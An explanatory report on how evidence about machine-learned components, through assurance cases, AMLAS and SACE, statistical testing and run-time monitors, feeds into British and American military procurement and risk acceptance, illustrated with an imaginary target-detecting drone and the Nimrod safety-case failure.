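# How academic research on AI assurance reaches military procurement and policy

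## What does it mean to assure a weapon system that uses AI?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what its users need and nothing unacceptable in a stated use. Regulators expect it before an airliner carries passengers, and defence ministries have built much of their buying process around getting it. Artificial intelligence makes assurance harder because older methods of showing that a system works were designed for software whose rules programmers wrote. Many new military systems contain a machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from data instead. Universities and research institutes publish methods intended to provide assurance for these components. Ministries have to decide which methods to recommend, which to demand from suppliers, and what to do when the evidence is thin and the armed forces want the system anyway.

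With too little assurance, a user may field a system that is still unsafe or hold back one that is ready. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the British Ministry of Defence (MOD), makes this point in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide for non-specialists.

### The basic terms

Dstl remarks in the guide that nobody would wear clothes designed for the North Pole on a tropical beach, and a similar example can explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose an expedition orders a polar coat, specifying a certain weight of down and waterproof seams. Testing means gathering data on how the coat behaves, such as by weighing the down and spraying the seams. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria, such as how many leaks are too many. Verification checks the coat against the order sheet. Validation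 checks that it meets the wearer's need in its real setting, which requires wearing it on the ice. A coat can pass verification and fail validation if the order sheet left out protection from wind. The polar conditions are the coat's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For a weapon, these would include terrain, weather and type of target.

An assurance case is a written structure of claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. (A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety.) For example, an expedition might claim that its coat keeps a person alive for eight hours at minus forty, and offer a cold-chamber trial as evidence. It then has to argue why a result from a still chamber holds on a windy plateau. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026)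 is most concerned with cases where the argument is weak, because claims and test results side by side look like assurance even when nobody has examined the inference between them. Testers always use a particular specimen, particular conditions, sampled points and chosen measures. Each of these has to correspond to operational reality before the result is much evidence of how the system will behave in the field.

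Dstl uses "test" to mean a pass-or-fail check of a single function, and "evaluation" to mean an overall judgement based on many tests and trials. Richard and colleagues use "testing" more broadly, for any generation of data under stated conditions. A buyer who reads that a supplier has "tested" a product should find out which meaning the supplier intends.

Assurance is never a guarantee. Dstl wants an assurance case to include honest attempts to make the system misbehave, and suspects that a team with no negative evidence has not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with the likelihood and consequences of failure, and with exposure, meaning how many copies are in use and for how long. A cheap drone that a military buys by the thousand may therefore need more evidence than its price suggests, even though each one flies only briefly.

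### Where evidence enters the procurement cycle

Procurement practice differs from country to country, but Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find six phases in a typical cycle. A drone that has to recognise armoured vehicles would pass through them roughly like this:

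| Phase | Work on the drone | Assurance evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | Commanders explain why they need to find armour, and where | None yet, but the stated use fixes what later claims must be about |
| 2. Specification of technical requirements | The ministry writes down detection rates, error limits and operating conditions | Asked for: each requirement needs a test that the drone could fail |
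| 3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders | Companies respond to the tender | Asked for in the tender; suppliers produce their first claims and results |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | The ministry compares bids and may run trials | Judged for the first time, often on the suppliers' own figures |
| 5. Contract and delivery management | The supplier builds, trains and delivers; the ministry tests and accepts | Asked for in the contract terms, produced in bulk, and judged at acceptance |
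| 6. Review | The ministry follows the drone's performance in service | Produced in use, and judged again after updates |

Goussac and Boulanin emphasize the second and fifth phases most. Requirements must be explicit, testable and suitable for a contract before the tender goes out, because adding them later is difficult. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. If a ministry leaves test results out of the contract, it may have no right to see them later.

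In practice, these phases often overlap and repeat for software and AI, as Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge. The US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) buys much of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has only two phases. Lugo and Davis (2026) describe them in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* In the planning phase, the acquisition team writes a test strategy alongside strategies for acquisition, cybersecurity and product support. In the execution phase, developers plan, code, build and test one release after another in short cycles, and evidence about one release does not automatically apply to later ones. The rules for acquisition are also changing. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the department's acquisition school, lists a new joint requirements process in January 2026 and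 a revised instruction on the whole acquisition framework in April.

Since April 2026, the UK's MOD has put software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a three-month fast track, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) from the Washington think tank CSIS. Contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. If the three months run to contract award, as the comparison implies, there is little time to judge evidence in phase four, and more depends on the contract terms and on testing afterwards.

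### Who asks for the evidence, and who decides

The programme office is the team in a ministry that buys a particular system and writes its requirements, test plans and contracts. It asks for most of the evidence. The supplier produces much of it, since it usually holds the training data, the model and the development records. Because the supplier also wants to sell the product, Goussac and Boulanin insist that states remain able to test supplier claims independently, either with their own experts or through third parties they trust.

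The MOD also applies the principle of independent testing during development. Under its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), one set of data trains the model, the development team uses a second to decide when training has gone far enough, and a separate verification team holds a third for its own check. The directive also warns MOD teams that they may have to set up extra assurance capabilities of their own when a supplier's evidence falls short.

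A safety regulator outside the programme sets safety rules and checks whether the programme follows them. The main British standards are Defence Standard 00-056 for system safety and 00-055 for safety-related software. Their American counterpart is MIL-STD-882E, whose current version dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A legal reviewer checks for the state whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this check, called a weapon review, of the states that have joined the protocol.

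The final decision rests with someone else, a named official who has to accept the risk that always remains. Richard and colleagues separate the decision to field a system from testing and evaluation. They note that it typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation, who weighs the test findings together with operational need, cost and schedule. In the United States, the official's rank has depended on the size of the risk. A 2013 instruction left medium and low safety risks to the programme manager, sent serious ones to the executive level above, and reserved high ones for the top acquisition official of the service or agency. The text of MIL-STD-882E, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, calls for a user representative to concur formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports later change the risk estimate, an official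 has to accept the revised risk.

In Britain, "risk owners" must judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence is adequate. Each major Ministry of Defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that assurance is in place across its AI projects. The most serious ethical risks are referred to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or to ministers. An assurance case can inform these decisions, but it does not settle them. An official may accept a weak case because the need is urgent, though a good case at least makes clear what the official accepted.

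### Why machine learning strains acceptance

Traditional acceptance relies on a chain linking requirements, code and tests. For example, a missile must not arm itself close to the launcher, so the system requirement sets a minimum distance. A high-level software requirement states what the software must do, which is compare the distance flown with that limit. Low-level requirements state how, including which sensor to read, how often, and what to do if the reading is missing. Programmers write code for each of these requirements, and testers write tests. An auditor can trace any line of code back to the reason for it, or trace the system requirement forward to the test that checks it.

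A high-level requirement such as "recognise an armoured vehicle" is easy to write, but nobody can write the low-level requirements beneath it, because nobody can set down in rules what makes a patch of pixels a tank at dusk, half behind a hedge. Developers instead collect labelled pictures and let a training algorithm find a mapping from image to label. The MOD says that with machine learning, traceability in both directions is often lost at the low-level requirements. Dstl describes the training data as a partial expression of the requirements, in effect a statement that pictures like these count as tanks. The loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, expresses some of the rest. If it treats all errors alike, the system will not learn that mistaking an ambulance for a tank is worse than missing a tank. In its directive, the MOD therefore asks for a demonstration that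 the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement, as a substitute for the lost traceability. How to make that demonstration convincing is a research question, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is one answer.

When a component's behaviour depends on data, the value of a test depends on the data used in it. Dstl compares testing on the training pictures to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers, and testing on unrelated pictures to examining a student of French in art history. Even with a well-made test set, a score of 95 per cent measures performance only on that set, and may reveal little about when and how the component will fail on the images a camera captures in the field. Lugo and Davis observe that exhaustive testing is infeasible. When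 a component fails a test, engineers have no faulty line of code to repair. They can add data, change the scoring or alter the network, but without knowing in advance what else will change.

Goussac and Boulanin attribute part of the difficulty to determinism: conventional hardware gives predictable outputs for the same inputs and conditions, and acceptance tests rely on that. But many trained image classifiers also return the same answer to the same picture every time. Testers still can't assume that a slightly different picture will get a similar answer, so testing a classifier on one picture tells them much less about how it will handle similar ones.

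Change also complicates assurance. A programme office may want to retrain its drone every few weeks as the enemy repaints vehicles or covers them with nets. Each retraining can cause unintended changes in behaviour, including through "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The MOD requires tests of both existing and new behaviours after every such update. Dstl calls for new tests after any change to data, algorithm or computing hardware. Hardware matters because the chip in the weapon may store numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the model. Even if the model stays the same, its performance can drift as real-world conditions diverge from the training data.

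The usual measures of maturity capture little of this. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues against technology readiness levels, the scale on which defence agencies rate how close a new technology is to use. The scale was made for hardware and stresses technical integration, so a component can score well even if its behaviour outside the training data is unknown.

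Some of the strain is old. Goussac and Boulanin recall that software engineers were complaining in the 1980s that step-by-step development suited complex programs badly. Frequent updates also cause problems for buyers of ordinary software. The missing low-level specification is a different kind of problem, which can't be solved by faster paperwork or more frequent testing. Goussac and Boulanin say this leaves ministries with a dilemma, in which they can either wait until a system meets the established standards or revise the standards. The MOD takes a position between the two, keeping the traditional approaches and adding requirements. It accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, but it rules out AI where the assurance process itself is too uncertain.

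### AI inside a weapon and AI that advises

The evidence also depends on the component's place in the chain of action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to arguments about "military AI" in general because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. It separates AI in weapons, such as software that steers a munition over the last stretch after the radio link is lost, from decision support, which processes intelligence or recommends targets to people. The MOD similarly distinguishes physical platforms from digital systems, but admits that the distinction is not always clear.

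If a tank classifier is inside a munition that has lost contact with its operator, an error can lead to a strike within seconds, with no one able to intervene. The assurance evidence has to cover error rates across the operational design domain, how the weapon behaves outside that domain or when a sensor fails, and any limits on its area of operation, operating time or functions. A run-time monitor, a conventional component that checks the learned one during use and can override it, may provide part of this evidence.

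On an analyst's screen, the same error leads to a strike only if people act on it. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at most half of what the ministry needs to know. It also needs to know how often analysts accept a wrong recommendation, how much time they have to check it, and whether they have another source to check it against. A better classifier could even make matters worse if analysts stop checking it. Wood and colleagues list the known hazards, including automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's output) and the way the framing of options affects judgement. The MOD expects errors in digital systems to be subtler than in physical ones, and recommends that teams identify alternative sources of information and work out how much the AI influences the operator's decision.

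This kind of evidence requires trials with people under realistic time pressure, not just software tests, and the testing literature contains little on such trials. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices for AI agents (systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory). They could not assess human supervision because the necessary human-subjects methods lay outside that collection. The legal position is also less settled. Goussac and Boulanin point out that some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty to conduct a weapon review would then not apply, even if the system's recommendations determine where weapons are directed.

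## How do researchers argue that a machine-learned component is safe enough?

Researchers increasingly use an assurance case to argue that a machine-learned component is safe enough. The format predates the current use of machine learning, and regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already ask for safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that such cases are becoming the consensus approach for machine learning in both industry and universities. The main difficulty is deciding which claims the case needs when nobody can trace the component's behaviour back to written rules.

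### Claims, argument and evidence

An imaginary drone has a camera that feeds a learned detector. When the detector classifies something on the ground as an armoured vehicle, it sends the picture to a human operator, who accepts or rejects the classification. All the figures for the drone below are also imaginary. The supplier reports that the detector made few mistakes in a test. Before anyone can conclude that the detector is safe enough to use, someone has to explain why the test pictures resemble those the drone will take, and why the remaining mistakes are tolerable.

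The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". An author starts from the overall claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a tree. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one. A circle holds evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Shapes at the side record the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a choice. Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context. A small hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet developed its support.

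Engineers can turn a tree into a reusable template, called a pattern, by leaving blanks for the details of a particular system. The notation is familiar in British defence. The MOD contributed to the standard, and its online safety toolkit, ASEMS Online, explains the notation in *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. A diagram makes a missing step easier to spot, but a complete diagram can still contain a bad inference.

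### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS provides patterns for machine-learned components and describes the work engineers must do to complete each pattern. York released it on 4 February 2021, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), a year after Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York. The method's current web page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives the launch year as 2022, but version 1 is dated February 2021. Version 1.1 existed by May 2022, and the University of York's *AMLAS Tool User Guide* (2022) follows that version.

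The table summarises the stages that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
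| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the originals, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
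| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The developers chose a suitable model and trained it adequately |
| 5. Verification | The measurable requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement on inputs absent from its development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of system and environment; operational scenarios | A log of expected errors; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

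Each stage also starts with a blank argument pattern and ends with a completed one. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the component. The team does this work alongside development and can return to an earlier stage if a later one gives a bad result.

The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before use and do not learn afterwards. Domain experts or regulators have to set the acceptable level of risk, because the method does not.

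### The drone detector, stage by stage

Scoping starts from a possible harm, here an operator approving an attack on a civilian vehicle because the detector proposed it. Suppose the drone's safety engineers decide to tolerate this for at most one in 10,000 civilian vehicles that pass under the camera. If they expect operators to reject nine out of ten wrong proposals, the detector may wrongly propose at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000. This requirement does not yet refer to neural networks or machine-learning metrics. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to account for backup components and human oversight when setting the requirement, and to allow for factors such as automation bias.

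In the second stage, the team turns this requirement into one it can measure on a model, and it must choose the unit of measurement carefully. A vehicle may stay in view for 300 frames of video. If the detector erred on one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly propose about one civilian vehicle in four at some point during the pass. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and real errors therefore cluster. For the same reason, requiring several frames to agree helps less than it would if errors were independent. The drone team therefore sets its limit per vehicle and per pass. AMLAS requires a performance requirement like this one and a robustness requirement, which for the drone means staying within the limit across a list of seasons, light levels, altitudes and degrees of concealment. To check that the new requirements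 still express the original intent, experts can review them or engineers can simulate a system that meets them.

This translation is difficult even in York's own worked example, a detector of stop signs for a self-driving car. Paterson and colleagues begin with three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then replace all three with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines misses, false alarms and the placement of boxes, so two detectors with the same score can make different mistakes. The 2021 guidance warns against relying too heavily on a single measure, and the stop-sign example comes close to doing so. However, Paterson and colleagues do require a justification for the threshold, and they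 later compare candidate models on misses and false alarms separately.

The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the drone, relevant pictures come from a similar camera at a similar height and show vehicles from the region where it will fly, not just those on the army's own training range. Complete data covers the listed conditions. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and occlusion for a system that recognizes 43 road signs, and they accept that most practical systems will have gaps. The drone team has to find its gaps, which might include ambulances under trees in snow, and explain why the detector is safe despite them.

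Accuracy largely depends on the labels. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Military analysts labelling a blurred shape under a net may disagree as much as the eye specialists did. Balance concerns how often each kind of vehicle appears in the data. A representative sample of traffic contains few ambulances, so the team would have to collect more images of them or generate synthetic ones.

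In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and test the candidates on internal data. Several may pass, and one may find more armour while another makes fewer wrong proposals. A detector that never proposed anything would meet the limit on civilian vehicles but find no armour. The developers have to justify the trade-off in their log. If every candidate fails, they go back to the data or the requirements.

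Verification, the fifth stage, must be independent of development, and for a critical component that may mean a separate team or organisation. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data to test models "to breaking point". The data must also be kept from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass a particular picture without fixing the general fault. An error rate on deliberately difficult pictures is a poor estimate of the rate in the field, so the drone's verifiers would also need a representative set. Mathematical proof can add to the tests, but its results are often hard to relate to real conditions. Knowing that a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in pixel values, to take an example from the guidance, is little help in predicting how it copes with rain.

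Under the 2021 guidance, engineers prepare for deployment by predicting what errors may occur in the inputs and outputs, designing the system to tolerate them, and testing the integrated system in realistic scenarios. In the 2025 version, this stage starts instead with a log of assumptions about hardware, software and environment, which engineers check against the actual platform. They rerun the verification tests on the drone's computer because it may be less precise than the training machines.

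Paterson and colleagues also give more weight to monitoring after deployment, including for changes that challenge the original safety requirements. Monitoring of a deployed system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard its designers had missed. In the drone example, the enemy might start moving troops in civilian lorries, and the team would have to reconsider what counts as a wrong proposal.

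### One branch and its weak link

The part of the drone's case that deals with wrong proposals might read as follows, from the top claim down to the evidence.

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The detector meets its allocated safety requirements over farmland in daylight |
| Assumption under goal 1 | The safety engineers set those requirements correctly, expecting operators to reject nine in ten wrong proposals |
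| Strategy | Argue over development and deployment separately (this branch follows development) |
| Goal 2 | A limit of one wrong proposal per 1,000 civilian vehicles, counted per pass, keeps the intent of the original requirement |
| Solution for goal 2 | Record of a review by drone operators and safety engineers |
| Goal 3 | The model stays within that limit |
| Strategy | Argue from tests on verification data |
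| Goal 3a | The model stays within the limit on the verification data |
| Solution for goal 3a | Test results: 6 wrong proposals among 12,000 civilian vehicles |
| Goal 3b | The verification data represent the traffic and conditions where the drone will fly |
| Solution for goal 3b | Data validation results and a comparison with recent footage from the area |
| Goal 3c | The verifiers worked independently of the developers |
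| Solution for goal 3c | Verification log, including who had access to the data |

Six errors in 12,000 is half the permitted rate, and the sample is reasonably large, which a claim about such rare errors requires. The assumption under goal 1 is much less well supported. Suppose it rests on a trial in which staff mixed randomly chosen civilian vehicles into the proposals, and operators rejected nine out of ten. Most of the vehicles were hatchbacks and tractors, which few people would mistake for armour. The detector's own mistakes are more likely to be things like lorries under tarpaulins, which also look like armour to a person.

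If operators reject only half of those, a detector with the highest permitted error rate would lead to five wrong approvals per 10,000 civilian vehicles, five times what the engineers allowed. Even at the error rate in the test, there would be two and a half. Retraining could lower the operators' rejection rate further, because it may remove the mistakes that are easy to spot and leave the hard ones.

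The drone can therefore be too dangerous even if all the claims about the model are true. The first pattern in AMLAS explicitly includes the assumption that the system's safety engineers got the requirements right, and Hawkins and colleagues say that the argument for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

York's companion method, SACE, covers this larger case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, meaning the requirements and limits that control those hazards. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, manage possible failures, plan for operation outside the intended context, and verify the system. SACE extends down to subsystem requirements,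 and AMLAS covers the learned components within those subsystems. York first issued SACE in July 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then splits into operation inside and outside the defined context. If dusk falls while the drone is still flying, for example, it has to detect that it has left the daylight conditions of its safety case and switch to a minimum-risk mode, perhaps by no longer proposing vehicles.

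SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined and leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. It covers the assurance of a single autonomous system before deployment. A ministry would need further methods to field a cooperating swarm or to manage a drone's safety in service.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed in March 2005, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

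The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost over £400,000, according to excerpts from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the MOD had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew the safety case existed. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one.

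Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose writers argued that a platform was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. He warned that GSN can encourage this because its diagrams start with the conclusion. He agreed with the York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a case should be an argument that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe.

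Some later accounts put more of the blame on safety cases than Haddon-Cave does. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls them a major contributor to the accident, citing his report. His 2017 account also blames poor design from the 1960s onwards, a history of fuel leaks that nobody treated as alarming, ageing aircraft and budget cuts. He considers the safety case the best chance to catch the fatal risk, and says the people who wrote it wasted that chance. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the MOD keep them, under the name "Risk Cases". He wanted the regulator or the armed services to write them instead of industry, keep them short, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role.

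AMLAS is open to the same criticism because its patterns also begin with a favourable conclusion, and a supplier under pressure can fill in every blank without looking hard for failures. Haddon-Cave's remedy of writing the safety case in-house is harder to apply to a learned component, since the supplier usually holds the data and development records. AMLAS's requirement for independent, deliberately difficult verification data offers some protection, but it applies to the model and would not expose a bad estimate of how operators behave.

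### Recording doubts and reviewing the case

Since version 3, the GSN standard has let authors add objections, called defeaters, to the tree by attaching each one to the claim or inference it challenges. For the drone, a reviewer could object that the operator trial used randomly chosen vehicles instead of the detector's own mistakes. This is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the link between the trial and the assumption without showing that the assumption is false. A second trial in which operators rejected only half of the detector's real mistakes would support a rebuttal, which is an argument against the assumption itself. The project team would then have to answer the objection or leave it visible to the official who accepts the risk.

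Recording objections in this way helps only if someone raises the right ones, and a team that believes its system is "safe anyway" may not raise them. Independent reviewers have less reason to share that belief. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement body, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry to regulate and oversee defence aviation independently.

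Reviewing a long safety case well is difficult. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do. They may have to search the documents for the argument, and some check the presentation instead of the reasoning. Reviewers following Kelly's procedure, which the GSN standard uses, criticize the argument last, after understanding it and checking its notation and completeness, so they may never reach that step if they run short of time.

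Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this work. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write prompts. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then reviewed assurance cases from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and grouped the strengths and faults they found by topic. Most of the models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. The models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help an author, so Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

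Much stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking is out of date. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative but miss the one flaw that matters. A review of the Nimrod case might have had all three qualities without mentioning the lack of fire suppression near the hot pipe. In a more demanding trial, researchers would plant serious flaws in otherwise good cases and count how many the model finds. Some flaws, such as the drone's unrepresentative operator trial, would be invisible to any human or machine reviewer who saw the finished case but not the trial records.

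### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Sujan (2016) notes that they are an accepted way for hazardous industries to demonstrate how they manage risk, but also points to studies from 2011 that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight.

The published applications of AMLAS mostly show that people can use it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists three, none of them a weapon: a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge, according to Paterson and colleagues. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might contribute to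 them. That discussion is a plausible benefit of using AMLAS, and the Nimrod's crews and engineers never had one like it. But having such discussions doesn't show that the projects made better decisions than they would have with ordinary test reports and a good hazard analysis.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of experienced officials the same evidence about a system with a fault known to the researchers but not to the officials. One group would receive the evidence as a structured case and the other as conventional reports, and the researchers would compare how many in each group approve the system. They would also need to include systems without serious faults, because a format that made officials reject everything would otherwise look effective.

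## What can tests, proofs and run-time monitors establish?

The lowest-level claims in an assurance case need evidence. For a learned component, most of that evidence comes from tests on sampled inputs, mathematical proofs, and monitors that run while the component is in use. Tests are by far the most common, and a reader can check their arithmetic by hand.

### How many trials without a failure?

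Suppose a component fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester makes n large enough that a component with failure rate p would get through cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

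| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

After n runs without a failure, testers often take the upper limit on the failure probability to be about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also uses this approximation. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. Among components with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, about one in twenty would pass by luck. To say that a particular component is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, an assessor would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how common good components are.

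A tester can allow for one failure by adding its probability to the formula:

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 1 per cent, the requirement rises from 299 trials to 473. The tester has to choose this rule in advance. A team that plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then carries on to 473 has given a bad component two chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly passing it from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. Some statistical methods let testers look at the results whenever they like, but according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, they need a small multiple of the ordinary number of runs.

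Even 473 may be too few. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four models of a cautious assessor who starts with some prior belief about the software. In all four, the assessor initially needs the same number of clean results. After a single failure, the number needed varies widely between the models, and in one of them no finite run of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. An official who hears that a system failed "only once" therefore needs to know what went wrong as well as how many trials there were.

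Strict tests also reject good components. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A team can plan for this by estimating the true rate first. Under the approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the team would need roughly 770 randomly chosen cases to show that a rate of 0.5 per cent is below a limit of 1 per cent.

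The imaginary drone's detector made six wrong proposals among 12,000 civilian vehicles. That is half the limit of one in 1,000, but six is the most it could have made and still be shown, with 95 per cent confidence, to meet the limit. This holds only if the 12,000 vehicles were independent and typical of the ones the drone will meet.

### When the field differs from the test

In the formula, every trial has the same probability of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) traces this style of testing to mechanical and electrical engineering. Engineers in those fields can hold conditions steady on a test bench, but the conditions for a camera over a battlefield vary.

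Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles in desert and 20 per cent in forest. The army tests it on a mix of 90 per cent desert and 10 per cent forest, then sends it to a region where the shares are 30 and 70:

- Test: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%
- Field: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%

The miss rate is almost five times as high, although the detector is unchanged. A larger test with the same mix would only make the 2.9 per cent estimate more precise.

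Reliability engineers call the shares in this sum an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the idea to teams of AI agents. It divides the possible inputs into groups of similar difficulty, measures failures in each group, and weights the results by how often each group occurs. If the weights are uncertain, the result is a range. A ministry that expects between 10 and 70 per cent forest should plan for a miss rate between 2.9 and 14.3 per cent.

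An operational design domain that only lists permitted conditions is therefore not enough to support a claim about failure rates. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about autonomous vehicles, which need a probability for each scenario as well as a list of scenarios. The drone team's list of seasons, light levels and altitudes also lacks these probabilities.

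Testing each condition separately is safer but takes more trials. If the army samples at random from its 90/10 mix, it needs about 2,990 trials to collect 299 in forest. It can instead pick forest pictures deliberately, as long as it reweights the results before quoting an overall rate. Separate results also matter for a weapon because the enemy has some control over the mix. Crews who learn that trees defeat the detector will park under trees, and the rate in the worst condition then becomes a better guide than any average.

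### When the trials repeat each other

Test pictures often come from video, so it is easy to collect thousands of them. By the formula, 3,000 frames without an error would rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the frames come from 30 flights, the 100 frames from each flight share the same weather, camera angle and perhaps vehicle, so their results tend to agree.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data. With n frames in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the frames are worth

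n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the 3,000 frames are worth about 98. A clean run of 98 rules out only a failure rate of about 3 per cent, thirty times the figure the supplier might quote. (The conversion is approximate, since the correction was made for averages and not for runs without failure.)

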